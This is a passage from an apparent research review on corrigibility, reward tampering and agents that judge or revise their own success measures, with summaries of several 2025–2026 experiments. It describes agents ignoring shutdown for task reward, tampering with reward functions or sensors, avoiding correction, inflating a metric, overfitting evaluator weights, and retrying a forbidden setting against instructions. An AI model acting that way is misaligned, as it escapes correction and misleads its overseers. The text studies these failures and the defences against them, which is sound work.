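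A large bonus for obedience would be less reliable than giving obedience priority over tasks. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30, an agent that could complete four more tasks by ignoring a shutdown command would gain 120, more than the bonus it gives up. Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build the priority in, because an agent might not learn it from examples. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent may learn that shutting down is always good or always bad.

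*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also gives the agent separate safety values and adapts the game from Garber and colleagues. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach provably satisfies criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences.

Strict priority suits a command as clear as "shut down". Benavoli and colleagues warn that a strict rule against killing could stop a robot from driving at all, because every journey carries some risk of death. Shutting down must also leave things in a safe state, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. The robot will obey mistaken shutdowns too, and being stopped doesn't show it what it got wrong, so people still have to find the error and correct the measure.

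### Who decides when the questions stop?

An agent uses its own model to calculate the value of asking another question, so the calculation may not reveal an error in that model. After 1,000 answers from the client who overstated excursions and food, the holiday assistant would estimate its remaining expected loss at about 0.1 and see almost no value in asking again, even though the client would actually be losing about 2.

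Someone else can reasonably value the same correction differently. Suppose Rob is sure that the hotel is worth between 0 and 20 to Alice, and her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time. Rob calculates that letting her decide loses 0.2 on average. Rob's developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Rob has misread Alice and that the hotel is worth −30 to her. The developer therefore calculates that letting her decide gains about 2.8 on average, which is worthwhile even if asking her reduces the gain by 1.

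Rob's confidence alone shouldn't change the developer's estimate, because Rob would be just as confident if its model were wrong. Independent evidence could change the estimate, such as comparing Rob's earlier predictions with what Alice said after her trips. If that evidence reduced the estimated chance of a misreading to one in a hundred, letting Alice decide would gain only about 0.1, and the developer could reasonably let Rob book without asking.

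## Can today's AI agents judge and improve their own measures?

An agent with a faulty model of its goal may see no value in asking another question, but it can still look for faults by other means, such as testing its answers or rewriting the checks it applies to them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how well language models do these things. Most of the experiments test skill. Testing whether an agent would distort a measure for its own benefit requires a different design, in which the agent has something to gain and is free to change the measure.

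### Producing answers or checking them

With a fixed amount of computation, a language model can write many solutions to a problem, or write fewer and check each one. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. In the first, called majority voting, the model submits the most common final answer. In the second, it writes several checks of each solution, each ending in a verdict, and submits the solution with the best average verdict.

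Earlier comparisons counted only the solutions, so they understated the computation that checking uses. A check can be twice as long as a solution, in which case eight solutions with four checks each use as much computation as 8 × (1 + 4 × 2) = 72 solutions without checks. On 128 competition mathematics problems, the model Llama-3.1-8B matched voting with a quarter as many solutions when it checked them, but it needed eight times as much computation in total. Beating voting's best result by 3.8 per cent took 128 times as much. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and checking was the better use of computation only beyond that point.

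Checking helps most on hard problems, where the correct answer may be too rare to win a vote. On the hardest problems, it raised the success rate by up to 30 per cent relative to voting. The models in these tests are now old, so the ratios have probably changed. A model trained to check needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that one without that training needed to reach the same success rate, so checking should become worthwhile at smaller computing budgets as models get better at it.

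Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing budget. If C is the amount of computation, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the computation, the model should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. The total number of checks then grows about ninefold, faster than the number of solutions, so checking takes a rising share of the budget.

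### When the checker makes mistakes

Voting works only if separate attempts can produce the same answer, as they can when the answer is a number. Two correct software patches rarely match line for line, so an agent that writes several needs a verifier to choose among them. The verifier will sometimes reject good patches and accept bad ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often such an agent succeeds. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it is a = tp. The chance that the verifier accepts it at all is s = tp + f(1 − p). If the agent makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, its chance of success is

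(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, this approaches a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Further attempts can't raise it above that ceiling.

For example, suppose p is 0.3, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1. Without a verifier, the agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time however many patches it writes, because it has no way to choose among them. With the verifier, it succeeds 27 per cent of the time after one attempt, 45 per cent after two and 77 per cent after eight. The rate approaches 79 per cent as attempts increase. The verifier therefore raises the success rate when the agent can make two or more attempts, but can only lower it when the agent has one.

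The same thing happened with a real verifier on 492 software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents. With one unfiltered attempt per issue, an agent solved 32.5 per cent. When a language model rejected patches it rated below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1 per cent, because this removed more than a fifth of the correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to submit instead. The best policy was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

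This count treats submitting nothing as no better than submitting a wrong patch. In the numerical example, filtering a single attempt reduces wrong submissions from 70 to 7 per cent of cases and correct ones only from 30 to 27 per cent. The filter is worth using if a wrong patch does at least a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good.

As with panels of reward models, extra judges help little when they share the same errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of just one changed the success rate on those problems by at most 0.3 percentage points, but raised it by up to 4.8 points on a set of science questions.

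Iyengar's program, SPLIT, estimates these error rates from a small sample of answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, and then divides the budget. In each setting, a version of it came within about 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. An adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents, for instance, was almost exactly right for the mathematics judges but lost 1.2 points on the science questions. An agent can therefore work out how much to check, but it needs some correct answers from outside, because the verifier's verdicts don't show how often they are wrong.

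*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examines a model that faces many problems with a shared budget of attempts. A problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer. The model can take the remaining problems in turn, or use a related model's past results to favour the ones it is more likely to solve. On a set of mathematics problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem and a perfect verifier, favouring the problems it was more likely to solve raised the share a small model solved from 14 to 27 per cent.

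In a separate run that varied the verifier's errors, this advantage was 11.1 points with no errors, 6.7 when the verifier accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers, and 0.6 when it accepted 5 per cent. Rejecting 20 per cent of correct answers did not reduce it. False acceptances matter more because only about 1.3 per cent of this model's attempts are correct, so a verifier that accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers lets through nearly four of them for each correct one. Problems the model can't solve then leave the pool with wrong answers, which frees attempts for the rest, and the order in which the model takes problems hardly matters. This result covers only the advantage of choosing problems well, and a verifier with these errors may still be useful for other reasons.

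The more attempts a model makes at a problem, the lower its verifier's error rate must be, just as the holiday assistant needed more accurate scores when it compared more itineraries. Bae calculates that, for the same problems, half of the largest possible advantage remains when the false acceptance rate multiplied by the number of attempts per problem is about 0.25. That is a rate of about 6 per cent with four attempts but only 1.6 per cent with 16. Learned verifiers are often less accurate than this. On science questions that a model seldom solved, nine reward models did about as well as chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

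### Building an evaluator from scratch

An AI system that improves itself needs to score each new version, and the established benchmarks are slow and expensive to run. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could build a cheaper evaluator that gives the same results. They gave each of nine language models one run, with three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trial runs.

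The agent had to build an evaluator with at least 100 questions, automatic graders and fixed weights that would give any model one score each for coding, professional work and reasoning. The targets were 14 established benchmarks. While building it, the agent could test four models and see reference scores on six of the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues then froze the evaluator, ran it on those four models and nine hidden ones, and compared its scores with all 14 benchmarks. This final run had a separate $120 limit.

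They judged the evaluators in two ways. Pairwise agreement is the percentage of pairs of models that the evaluator puts in the same order as the benchmark, so giving every model the same score yields 50 per cent. Benchmarks sometimes order the models differently from one another, so no evaluator with a single ranking in each domain could exceed 91.2 per cent. The other measure, Score, also requires the evaluator's scores to have the right level and spread, and 100 means perfect agreement. If three models get 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on a benchmark and an evaluator gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, its pairwise agreement is 100 per cent but its Score is 13.

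| Who designed the evaluator | Pairwise agreement (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 74.9 | 22.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.5 | 22.8 |
| People (random sample of public tasks) | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.8 | 22.0 |
| Opus 5 | 64.9 | 21.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.7 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.3 | 17.0 |

The ninth agent, Fable 5, is missing because its evaluator used up the final budget after producing 20 of the 39 scores it owed.

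The human-designed sample contains 120 equally weighted questions from 16 public sources, 40 for each domain. The method is simple, but it uses human judgment, since people chose the sources, the quotas and the graders. On the 12 models that completed the sample, seven of the eight agents' evaluators had a higher Score than the sample, but only four ordered more pairs correctly. The best agent covered about 60 per cent of the distance from a constant score to the ceiling, compared with 44 per cent for the sample. Each agent was run only once, so the order of the agents in the table could easily change.

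All the Scores are low, partly because the targets conflict. Six models that average 88 per cent on one coding benchmark average less than 1 per cent on another, and no single coding score can match both.

Grok's evaluator was the best at ordering pairs and had the lowest recorded running cost. Its final run cost $8.63, while Fable 5.1's and Opus 5's cost more than $100 each with about the same number of questions. When Grok tried hard questions, the models used up their allowance before giving an answer, so it switched to short tasks that ordinary code could grade. Fable 5.1 kept long professional tasks and used another language model to grade some of them. The running cost recurs, so at these average costs a laboratory scoring 1,000 versions of a system would pay about $660 with Grok's evaluator and $8,400 with Fable 5.1's.

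### What the agents got wrong and what they repaired

Grok made part of its evaluator worse by refining it. It recorded which questions the visible models had passed, then searched for weights that would reproduce the known differences between those models. Six of its 20 questions on professional work ended up with 94 per cent of the weight. Zhang and colleagues recalculated its results using the same answers but equal weights. On the 12 models they used for comparison, the Score rose from 22 to 37, well above that of every other agent's evaluator, and the pairwise agreement stayed at 76 per cent. Grok had fitted the weights for professional work to three models, so many weightings would have looked equally good, and it had no evidence for the one it chose.

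DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to write questions that were easy to grade, but some contained their own answers. A letter-counting question included the string that the model had to output, and a time-conversion question included the converted time. Most models scored near the maximum on DeepSeek's coding and professional tasks, so those tasks did little to distinguish between them.

In the eight spreadsheet tasks in GPT-6 Astra's evaluator, 46 of 96 responses reached the length limit without a final answer. Yet these tasks were among the evaluator's most useful, and removing them lowered its agreement on professional work by 13 percentage points. The tasks seem to have separated the models partly by whether the models could finish within the limit. That separation happened to match the benchmarks, but it might not for models that write more briefly.

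Agreement with the visible benchmarks also didn't reliably predict agreement with the hidden ones. Fable 5.1 had the highest Score on the six visible benchmarks, and Grok had the highest on the eight hidden ones. This may reflect overfitting, but the two groups contain different kinds of benchmark, so an evaluator's Score could differ between them even without overfitting.

The agents also found real faults. When a trial memo scored 11 out of 12, GPT-6 Astra found that the grader checked for a statistic the question hadn't requested, so it added the request to the question. It also relaxed a grader that accepted only one design for an open-ended task. GLM-5.3 corrected wrong answers in its own answer key. Kimi K3 saw trial scores near the maximum and added five hard coding problems, which improved its Score but slightly reduced its pairwise agreement. The agents were better at fixing visible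 defects in individual questions than at judging whether a change would improve the evaluator as a whole.

### Revising the checks during a task

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its checks while it works on a single task. One part of the system, the actor, does the task, and another, the evaluator, uses tools to inspect the result. For example, the evaluator might open a workbook and recalculate its totals instead of looking only at the column headings. The same language model plays both parts, and its weights stay fixed. Only the instructions, checklists, procedures and other written material that guide each part change.

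The actor makes two attempts in each of three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, an editor can propose changes to the actor, the evaluator or both. To test a new evaluator, the system has the old and new versions inspect the same outputs. A reviewer then compares the two reports twice, in opposite orders, and the new version replaces the old one only if it wins both times. A new actor replaces the old one only if it produces an output that the system selects as the best so far.

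The table shows average results over three runs. AutomationBench consists of 600 office workflows, the banking test has 97 customer-service tasks, and the last column gives average quality on 133 professional assignments. "Actor search," another method, searches for better actor instructions without changing the evaluator.

| Method | AutomationBench (% passed) | Banking (% passed) | Professional work (% quality) |
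|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six attempts, original evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| The same, without revising the evaluator | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
| The same, without new inspections | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| Actor search, using its own judgements | 31.8 | 41.2 | 78.0 |
| Actor search, using the benchmark's scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

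Revising the evaluator added 1.6 points on AutomationBench, or about ten tasks in 600. The standard deviation between runs was nearly 2 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance. Scores were higher with the revision on all three sets of tasks, though, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

A test with fixed outputs gives better evidence. Lin and colleagues took six existing outputs for each AutomationBench task and had different evaluators choose among them. The original evaluator chose a passing output for 31.2 per cent of tasks and the revised one for 35.8 per cent. Since the outputs were the same, the 4.6-point gain came entirely from better judgement. But the revised evaluator had already been through three rounds of the same task, so some of what it learned may apply only to that task.

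The system's 37.0 per cent is 5.6 points below the best result with outside feedback, but the two results differ in method as well as feedback. The last two rows of the table use the same search method with different feedback, and using the benchmark's scores raises the result on AutomationBench by 10.8 points. An agent at work would not have this feedback, because the same scores decide whether the final output passes. Still, the gap roughly indicates how much a correct measure would help, and revising the evaluator achieved only a small part of that gain.

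One reason is that the actor, evaluator and reviewer can all misread the same evidence. In a finance task, the evaluator mistook the date a file was saved for the date of a business event and chose a failing output. The system rejected 89 per cent of the actor changes that made the output worse. But of the accepted changes that made any difference, more than a fifth made the output worse.

The agent also couldn't revise the task's requirements, the reviewer's instructions or the rules for accepting changes. It could improve how it looked for evidence of success, but it couldn't make a task easier by dropping a requirement. The number of rounds was fixed too, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent can tell when further revision is no longer worthwhile.

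### A research agent that kept its metric

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which language-model agents ran more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. In each experiment, an agent changed how a program was trained, ran it, and kept the change if a score improved.

One of the two projects sorted books into nested clusters. Its main score, coherence, measured how similar the books in a cluster were, averaged over three levels with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent found it could raise coherence by allowing many more clusters. Small clusters are coherent almost by definition, but a cluster of one book is useless to someone browsing. The engineers had to limit the structure and add a measure of whether the clusters were usable. Even then, none of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster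 size together. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflicted, and the engineers designed a separate step to handle the conflict.

They call this failure metric fixation, and report that the agent never questioned whether coherence was the right measure or whether the targets were feasible. But the agent wasn't allowed to change the evaluator, which the engineers had fixed to stop the agent from inflating its own score. It could only alter the training settings, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that its acceptance of the metric was by design. They also suggest that questioning a metric takes a kind of reasoning that current models don't perform reliably. The study gives weak support for this, because an agent that doubted the metric could have done nothing about it. A fairer test would ask the agent to criticise the metric, or let it propose a replacement for the engineers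 to approve.

The other project is a counterexample. Its score measured how often a customer's next purchase was among six recommended books. While testing an unrelated change, the agent noticed that the program covered only about 17 per cent of the catalogue. It built a fallback that used the books' text to cover the rest, though nobody had asked for this and the score didn't reward it. The agent had seen statistics that revealed the gap, and it was free to act on them. It could evidently notice something important that its score left out, at least when it had the evidence.

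The agents were worse at deciding which experiments were worth running. Chandran and colleagues found that they didn't weigh what an experiment might reveal against the computation it would use, and treated a 15-hour run like a 30-minute one. One agent spent ten experiments in a row on an idea that brought almost no improvement. It also kept retrying another setting, which failed at least six times, although its instructions said not to try it again. An agent that can't keep track of what it has already learned will misjudge the value of further evidence, even with a good stopping rule.

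### Ability or motive?

Almost all of these results are about ability. The studies of solving and checking measure how accurate a method is for a given amount of computation, and the model gains nothing if a wrong answer passes. The system in *Verify by Doing* also has little to gain from leniency, because its evaluator has to choose among outputs and praising them all equally would leave it no basis for choosing.

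Some of the mistakes in *EvalResearchBench* look more suspicious. Grok adjusted its weights until the visible results came out right, but its instructions told it to compare its scores with the visible ones, and an honest agent with so few models to learn from could have made the same mistake. DeepSeek chose questions that were convenient to grade, but its budget was limited, which is a good reason to prefer cheap grading. Convenience would be a better explanation if DeepSeek had kept writing questions that contained their answers when it had plenty of time and money.

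In the same study, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were both designers and hidden candidates. If one of them ranked higher on its own evaluator than on the others, that would not be clear evidence of favouritism. None of the three had access to the hidden candidates while it worked, and a model might do better on its own questions because it finds that style of question easier.

Amazon's clustering agent raised its score at the expense of what the engineers wanted. It exploited a measure that people had set for it, rather than refining the measure to suit itself. The same kind of over-optimisation occurs with reward models.

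An experiment on motive could remove the agent's stake in the outcome, as Exley and Kessler did with people. Two groups of agents would revise the same evaluator with the same evidence and budget. In one group, the revised evaluator would score the agent's own later work and determine its reward. In the other, it would score someone else's work, and the agent's reward would be fixed. If agents loosened the evaluator's checks only when their own reward depended on it, lack of skill couldn't explain the difference.

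## What keeps an agent's refinement honest?

An agent has a motive to distort its measure of success only if it gains from the score, as most agents do. Designers can set the agent's objective so that it gains nothing by steering the measure, restrict how the measure changes, or check the results independently.

### Removing the reason to steer

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent could gain by interfering with its reward. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, linking the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. If every chain from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent can gain only by making the variable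 more informative. An arrow means only that one variable may affect another, so a diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove one exists.

In one example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks instead. The user corrects the reward function if the agent crosses the user's square, which lies on the direct route to the objects. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses them to make the rewards for rocks and diamonds both positive, then collects both.

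One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its present reward function. But if it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks, much like the "realistic" chess program that resists repairs. To prevent this, the agent can plan as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions, even if that function later changes. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it crosses the user's square on its way, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

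This agent also has no reason to seek a correction, so people have to do all the refining. It won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may push rocks into the goal area only to push them out again after a correction.

In direct learning, as in assistance games, the agent's goal is to satisfy the user's real wishes, and it treats whatever the user tells it as evidence of them. In the grid, this agent goes to the user at once if it trusts the correction, and it ignores sources it knows are unreliable. But it never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how the evidence relates to the user's wishes. The designer has to specify that relation, and if the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

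In the counterfactual design, the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned under a fixed safe policy. This design avoids this problem if the agent can learn how people's corrections come about. But the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if a robot finds a new and dangerous shortcut and its owner forbids it, the robot may ignore the owner because, under the safe policy, the owner would never have thought to forbid it.

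Both learning designs still give the agent a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Suppose an hour of questions would improve a holiday by 3 but lower the client's utility by 5. An agent that counts both effects won't ask, but one whose objective covers only the holiday will. That agent can't choose the answer, but it gains from learning it even when the questioning harms the client.

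An agent can also leave its reward function alone and feed it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect stick pictures of diamonds over its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about the world, since an agent that has covered its camera can still know where the real diamonds are. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. These results concern what idealised agents would gain, and Everitt and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether trained systems behave accordingly.

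### Changing the measure in stages

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves agents and their evaluators together. During each stage of the search, one fixed evaluator grades all the agents that need an evaluator, while the system tests rival evaluators on cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on those cases. After a replacement, the system erases every grade that depended on the old evaluator, so an agent can't keep a high grade because that evaluator was lenient.

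The score is a cautious measure of the evaluator's accuracy, the fifth percentile of a Bayesian estimate. An evaluator with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.64, and one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73, so a short lucky run isn't enough to win. The stages also end at points set in advance, so no one can end a stage when a rival's record looks best.

The protection depends on how many known cases there are and how well they represent other cases. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within η of an evaluator's true score on the reference set, choosing the evaluator with the highest estimate can lower the true score by at most 2η. With 100 test cases, an evaluator that is right 80 per cent of the time typically scores within about 4 points of that figure, so a replacement could be up to 8 points worse if both estimates are off by 4. With 1,600 cases, the figures fall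 to 1 and 2 points. But an evaluator can also improve on the reference cases without improving on others, and measuring its score more precisely on the same kind of case doesn't prevent that.

On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the system's best coding agent solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a search with fixed evaluation. The system used grades from an evolving code reviewer as well as the benchmark's own tests, so some of the gain may come from having a second source of grades. In scientific writing, the share of papers accepted by a panel of AI agents rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent. The reviewers were not human, so this doesn't show that people would have accepted more.

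Iacob and colleagues also reward new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. Earlier reviewers had been more lenient with AI work, but this reward produced one that was equally strict with human and AI work. But the rule treats all those accepted papers as bad, so it penalises a reviewer for recognising a good one.

Lin and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens without known cases. For comparison with *Verify by Doing*, they ran an adapted version of the Red Queen method that had to rely on what it could observe during each task. It passed 33.7 per cent of the office workflows and 41.2 per cent of the banking tasks, 2.5 and 0.7 points more than choosing the best of six attempts. The missing answers may not be the only reason these gains are small, because Lin and colleagues also restarted the search for every task and allowed only three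 rounds.

Double Ratchet selects evolving metrics using an anchored reference set, a fixed set of cases with trusted judgements. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives a precise rule for this kind of design, accepting a revised reward only if it correctly judges every labelled case that the old reward did, plus at least one more. If the reward starts with 70 of 100 labelled cases right, the rule allows at most 30 revisions.

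Overall agreement can still fall when someone adds harder cases. A reward that scores 80 of 100 cases correctly drops to 67 per cent if it scores 20 new ones wrongly, although it has become no worse. The rule also doesn't cover cases without labels, so a revision that fixes one labelled case could make the reward wrong on many unlabelled ones.

A reviser could also match the trusted scores by writing the answers into the measure. To prevent this, *SkillLift* (2026) restricts how a language model may revise a rubric, or scoring checklist. When the rubric ranks written skills differently from a few trusted scores, the model may add or strengthen only criteria that a judge can apply to the visible text, and it may not guess at hidden answers.

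### Real tests and separate custody

Some agents can check their measures against the task itself. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, a team of language-model agents that built a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online game. Real games are slow, so the agents trained the program in a simulator against simulated opponents and graded it with simulated exams. The program played real people at regular intervals, and the agents corrected the simulator, opponents and exams where they differed from the live game.

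Over 20 days, live games led to 184 corrections, including repairs to the software that connected the program to the game. The program's rating rose from 6,000 to about 15,000, which put it in the server's top 100. One version finished first in the exam 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 12.8 per cent for its predecessor, but its live rating then fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The connection software failed in 18 of those games, but the agents also found a weakness in the early and middle game that had not shown up in the exam.

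A measure can also match reality by accident. At one stage the exam matched the live results only because two errors cancelled out. The simulated opponents were too strong late in the game, and the simulator exaggerated how fast the program's own position grew. Comparing individual turns and battles can reveal errors that don't show up in an overall score.

AutoTavern also retested each new version on random games that had not been used to select it. In one case, the best of many snapshots had seemed 1.2 to 2.1 points better than before, but was 0.7 points worse on new games. For live results, Ma and Wang excluded games with software failures from their main averages, but identified those games from the logs before looking at the results. The latest versions' average finishing place was 2.37 without these games and 2.54 with them, so choosing freely which games to count could have noticeably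 changed the result.

The study covers one game under one version of its rules. Ma and Wang found that training against corrected rather than uncorrected opponents raised the share of first places in the exam from 20.9 to 27.2 per cent. They did not run the whole project without live games or retests, so nobody knows how much those contributed.

None of these checks works if the agent can change the standard it has to meet. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an Amazon system for running agents under explicit permissions, written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. If an agent edits the system and breaks a proved guarantee, the new version doesn't compile. But if the agent weakens the wording of the guarantee, it may compile. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the optimiser to hold the specification and evaluation criteria,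 under a separate permission.

Eisenach and colleagues apply the same division to agents' instructions. One agent can read the logs of agents it supervises and propose better instructions, but only a person can publish them. They report no measured gain from these uses, and their experiments concern other parts of the system, such as how much work agents can do with limited tools.

Keeping the measure outside the agent's control prevents the agent from loosening it, but also from fixing its flaws. Amazon's book-clustering agent couldn't alter its evaluator, yet it made the clusters less useful by raising their coherence score. An agent should therefore be able to propose changes to its measure, with evidence, even if it can't adopt them.

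### How much improvement appears when nothing improves?

Whoever holds the criteria still has to distinguish improvement from luck. Suppose an agent tests ten versions of a scoring rule on 100 cases each and reports the best result. If every version has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the best will score about 58 per cent on average. A reviewer can measure this effect in a real procedure by putting an unchanged scoring rule through every step and recording how much it seems to improve. Statisticians call the result a null.

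In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that train on their own answers. They put an untrained copy of the model Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained ones. When it answered 200 mathematics problems once each on two occasions, it seemed to have learned 6 and forgotten 9. In a further test, they traced most such changes to how the server batches requests.

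Another common statistic counts a problem as newly within reach if the model failed it 128 times before training and solves it at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. But the untrained model, when tested again, solved 7 of the 25 competition problems it had failed, because rare successes are easy to miss. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37 per cent chance of failing every attempt in the first test, and a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the second.

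Requiring two successes removed all seven false gains. But when Xu and colleagues compared the untrained model with itself 110 times, the stricter rule still produced false gains for 5.8 per cent of the problems the model had failed. So reviewers have to measure repeatedly how often false gains appear without any training. Four evaluations of the untrained model were too few, while nine gave an estimate within 2 percentage points of the full result. These evaluations often require no extra work, because researchers already evaluate the untrained model at the start of every training run.

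Xu and colleagues then combined 11 such evaluations and applied a statistical test to each problem, which showed no gains in the untrained model. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, while self-training improved results on at most 2. On the 10 problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference could be due to chance. The experiments covered only one family of models and three short rounds of training.

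The audit also found that two forms of self-training made the model unable to solve 88 and 106 problems, out of a set of 1,163, that it could solve before, compared with about 8 for the null. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses.

In another experiment, a model received its reward from a majority vote among its own answers. During one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent, while the share of test answers that reached the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent. An agent that tracked only the vote's accuracy would have thought the model was improving and missed its collapse.

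To detect selective stopping, a reviewer also has to run the unchanged item through the agent's stopping rule. If the agent stops at the first success, a reviewer who runs a fixed number of tests will miss the inflated score. The reviewer therefore needs the whole procedure, including any attempts the agent discarded.

### Testing when an agent stops

When a reviewer can't see an agent's procedure, the agent's final choices can still be used to test whether it stops gathering evidence at sensible times. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out a test that uses choices from two or more tasks, much as economists use shoppers' purchases at different prices to test whether the shoppers choose consistently. The reviewer needs to know how often the agent makes each choice when each possible answer is true,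 but not what evidence the agent saw or when it stopped.

Suppose an agent decides whether bookings suit the client. A wrong decision loses 10 on a weekend trip and 100 on a trip for surgery, and reaching a given accuracy takes the same effort for both. The agent is right 95 per cent of the time about weekends and 80 per cent of the time about surgery, so its expected losses are 0.5 and 20. If it swapped the effort it puts into the two tasks, they would be 2 and 5. The total would fall from 20.5 to 7 with the same total effort, so the agent can't be choosing optimally when to stop gathering evidence, given these stakes, however hard evidence is to gather.

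Now suppose the agent is right 80 per cent of the time about weekends and 95 per cent of the time about surgery. Raising accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent reduces the expected loss by 1.5 on a weekend trip and by 15 on a surgery trip. The agent's choices therefore make sense if it counts the burden of gathering the extra evidence as between 1.5 and 15. If the evidence takes 20 more questions and each one places a burden of 1 on the people who answer it, the real burden is 20. The agent is then either ignoring part of that burden or overestimating the stakes, and telling it the real stakes would help show which.

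This inference has several limits. The theorem assumes unlimited trials. With 100 trials per task, an outsider could easily distinguish 95 per cent accuracy from 80 per cent, but not reliably from 92 per cent. Someone must also know the right answer in each trial. The test also assumes that evidence is equally hard to get in every task. If evidence about surgery is much harder to get, 80 per cent accuracy may be reasonable there.

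An agent can also pass the test while pursuing the wrong goal. A committee chair who wants to hire every candidate may stop the discussion at the best moment for getting them hired. If the outsider leaves the stakes open, the chair can pass under stakes that make this behaviour look optimal, so the outsider has to fix them at their true values. If the costs are open too, any choices would be consistent with an agent that is indifferent to every result and gets its evidence free. Krishnamurthy excludes this trivial explanation by requiring the test's conditions to hold by a margin.

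Failing the test doesn't prove a selfish motive, because an agent may stop at a poor time through lack of skill. An agent that knows about the test might also change its behaviour to pass it. Krishnamurthy discusses how a radar could hide its goals from an observer who uses a related test.

### Which remedy blocks which fault?

The table compares these remedies by the three forms of self-serving refinement: steering, selective stopping and shifting costs onto other people.

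| Remedy | Steering | Selective stopping | Shifted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring later changes to the reward | Removes the motive | Removes the motive to protect a convenient goal | Removes the motive to ask about the goal |
| Direct learning or counterfactual reward | Removes the motive | Protects the agent's goal, but not its reports to others | May make it worse |
| Staged changes with known cases | Blocks changes that do worse on those cases | Helps if the stages end at preset points | No effect |
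| Regular tests on the real task | Reveals it if real results suffer | Helps if the schedule and exclusions are preset | No effect |
| Separate custody of the criteria | Blocks direct changes to the criteria | Helps if the custodian decides when testing ends | Helps only if the custodian limits spending |
| Measured null | No effect | Reveals inflated scores if the reviewer can repeat the procedure | No effect |
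| Revealed-preference test | May reveal it if the true stakes are known | May reveal it if the true stakes are known | May reveal it if the real cost is known |

The hardest problem to catch is an agent shifting the burden of refinement onto other people, because most of the checks examine the measure's quality, which extra questions usually improve. The direct remedy is to count the full burden of each answer against the agent. A custodian could instead cap the number of answers, and a rough cap would be enough where the loss changes as gradually as it did for the holiday assistant. Any such limit has to cover people's time. L3M's budgets count calls to a language model, so they would not stop an agent from asking a client hundreds of questions.

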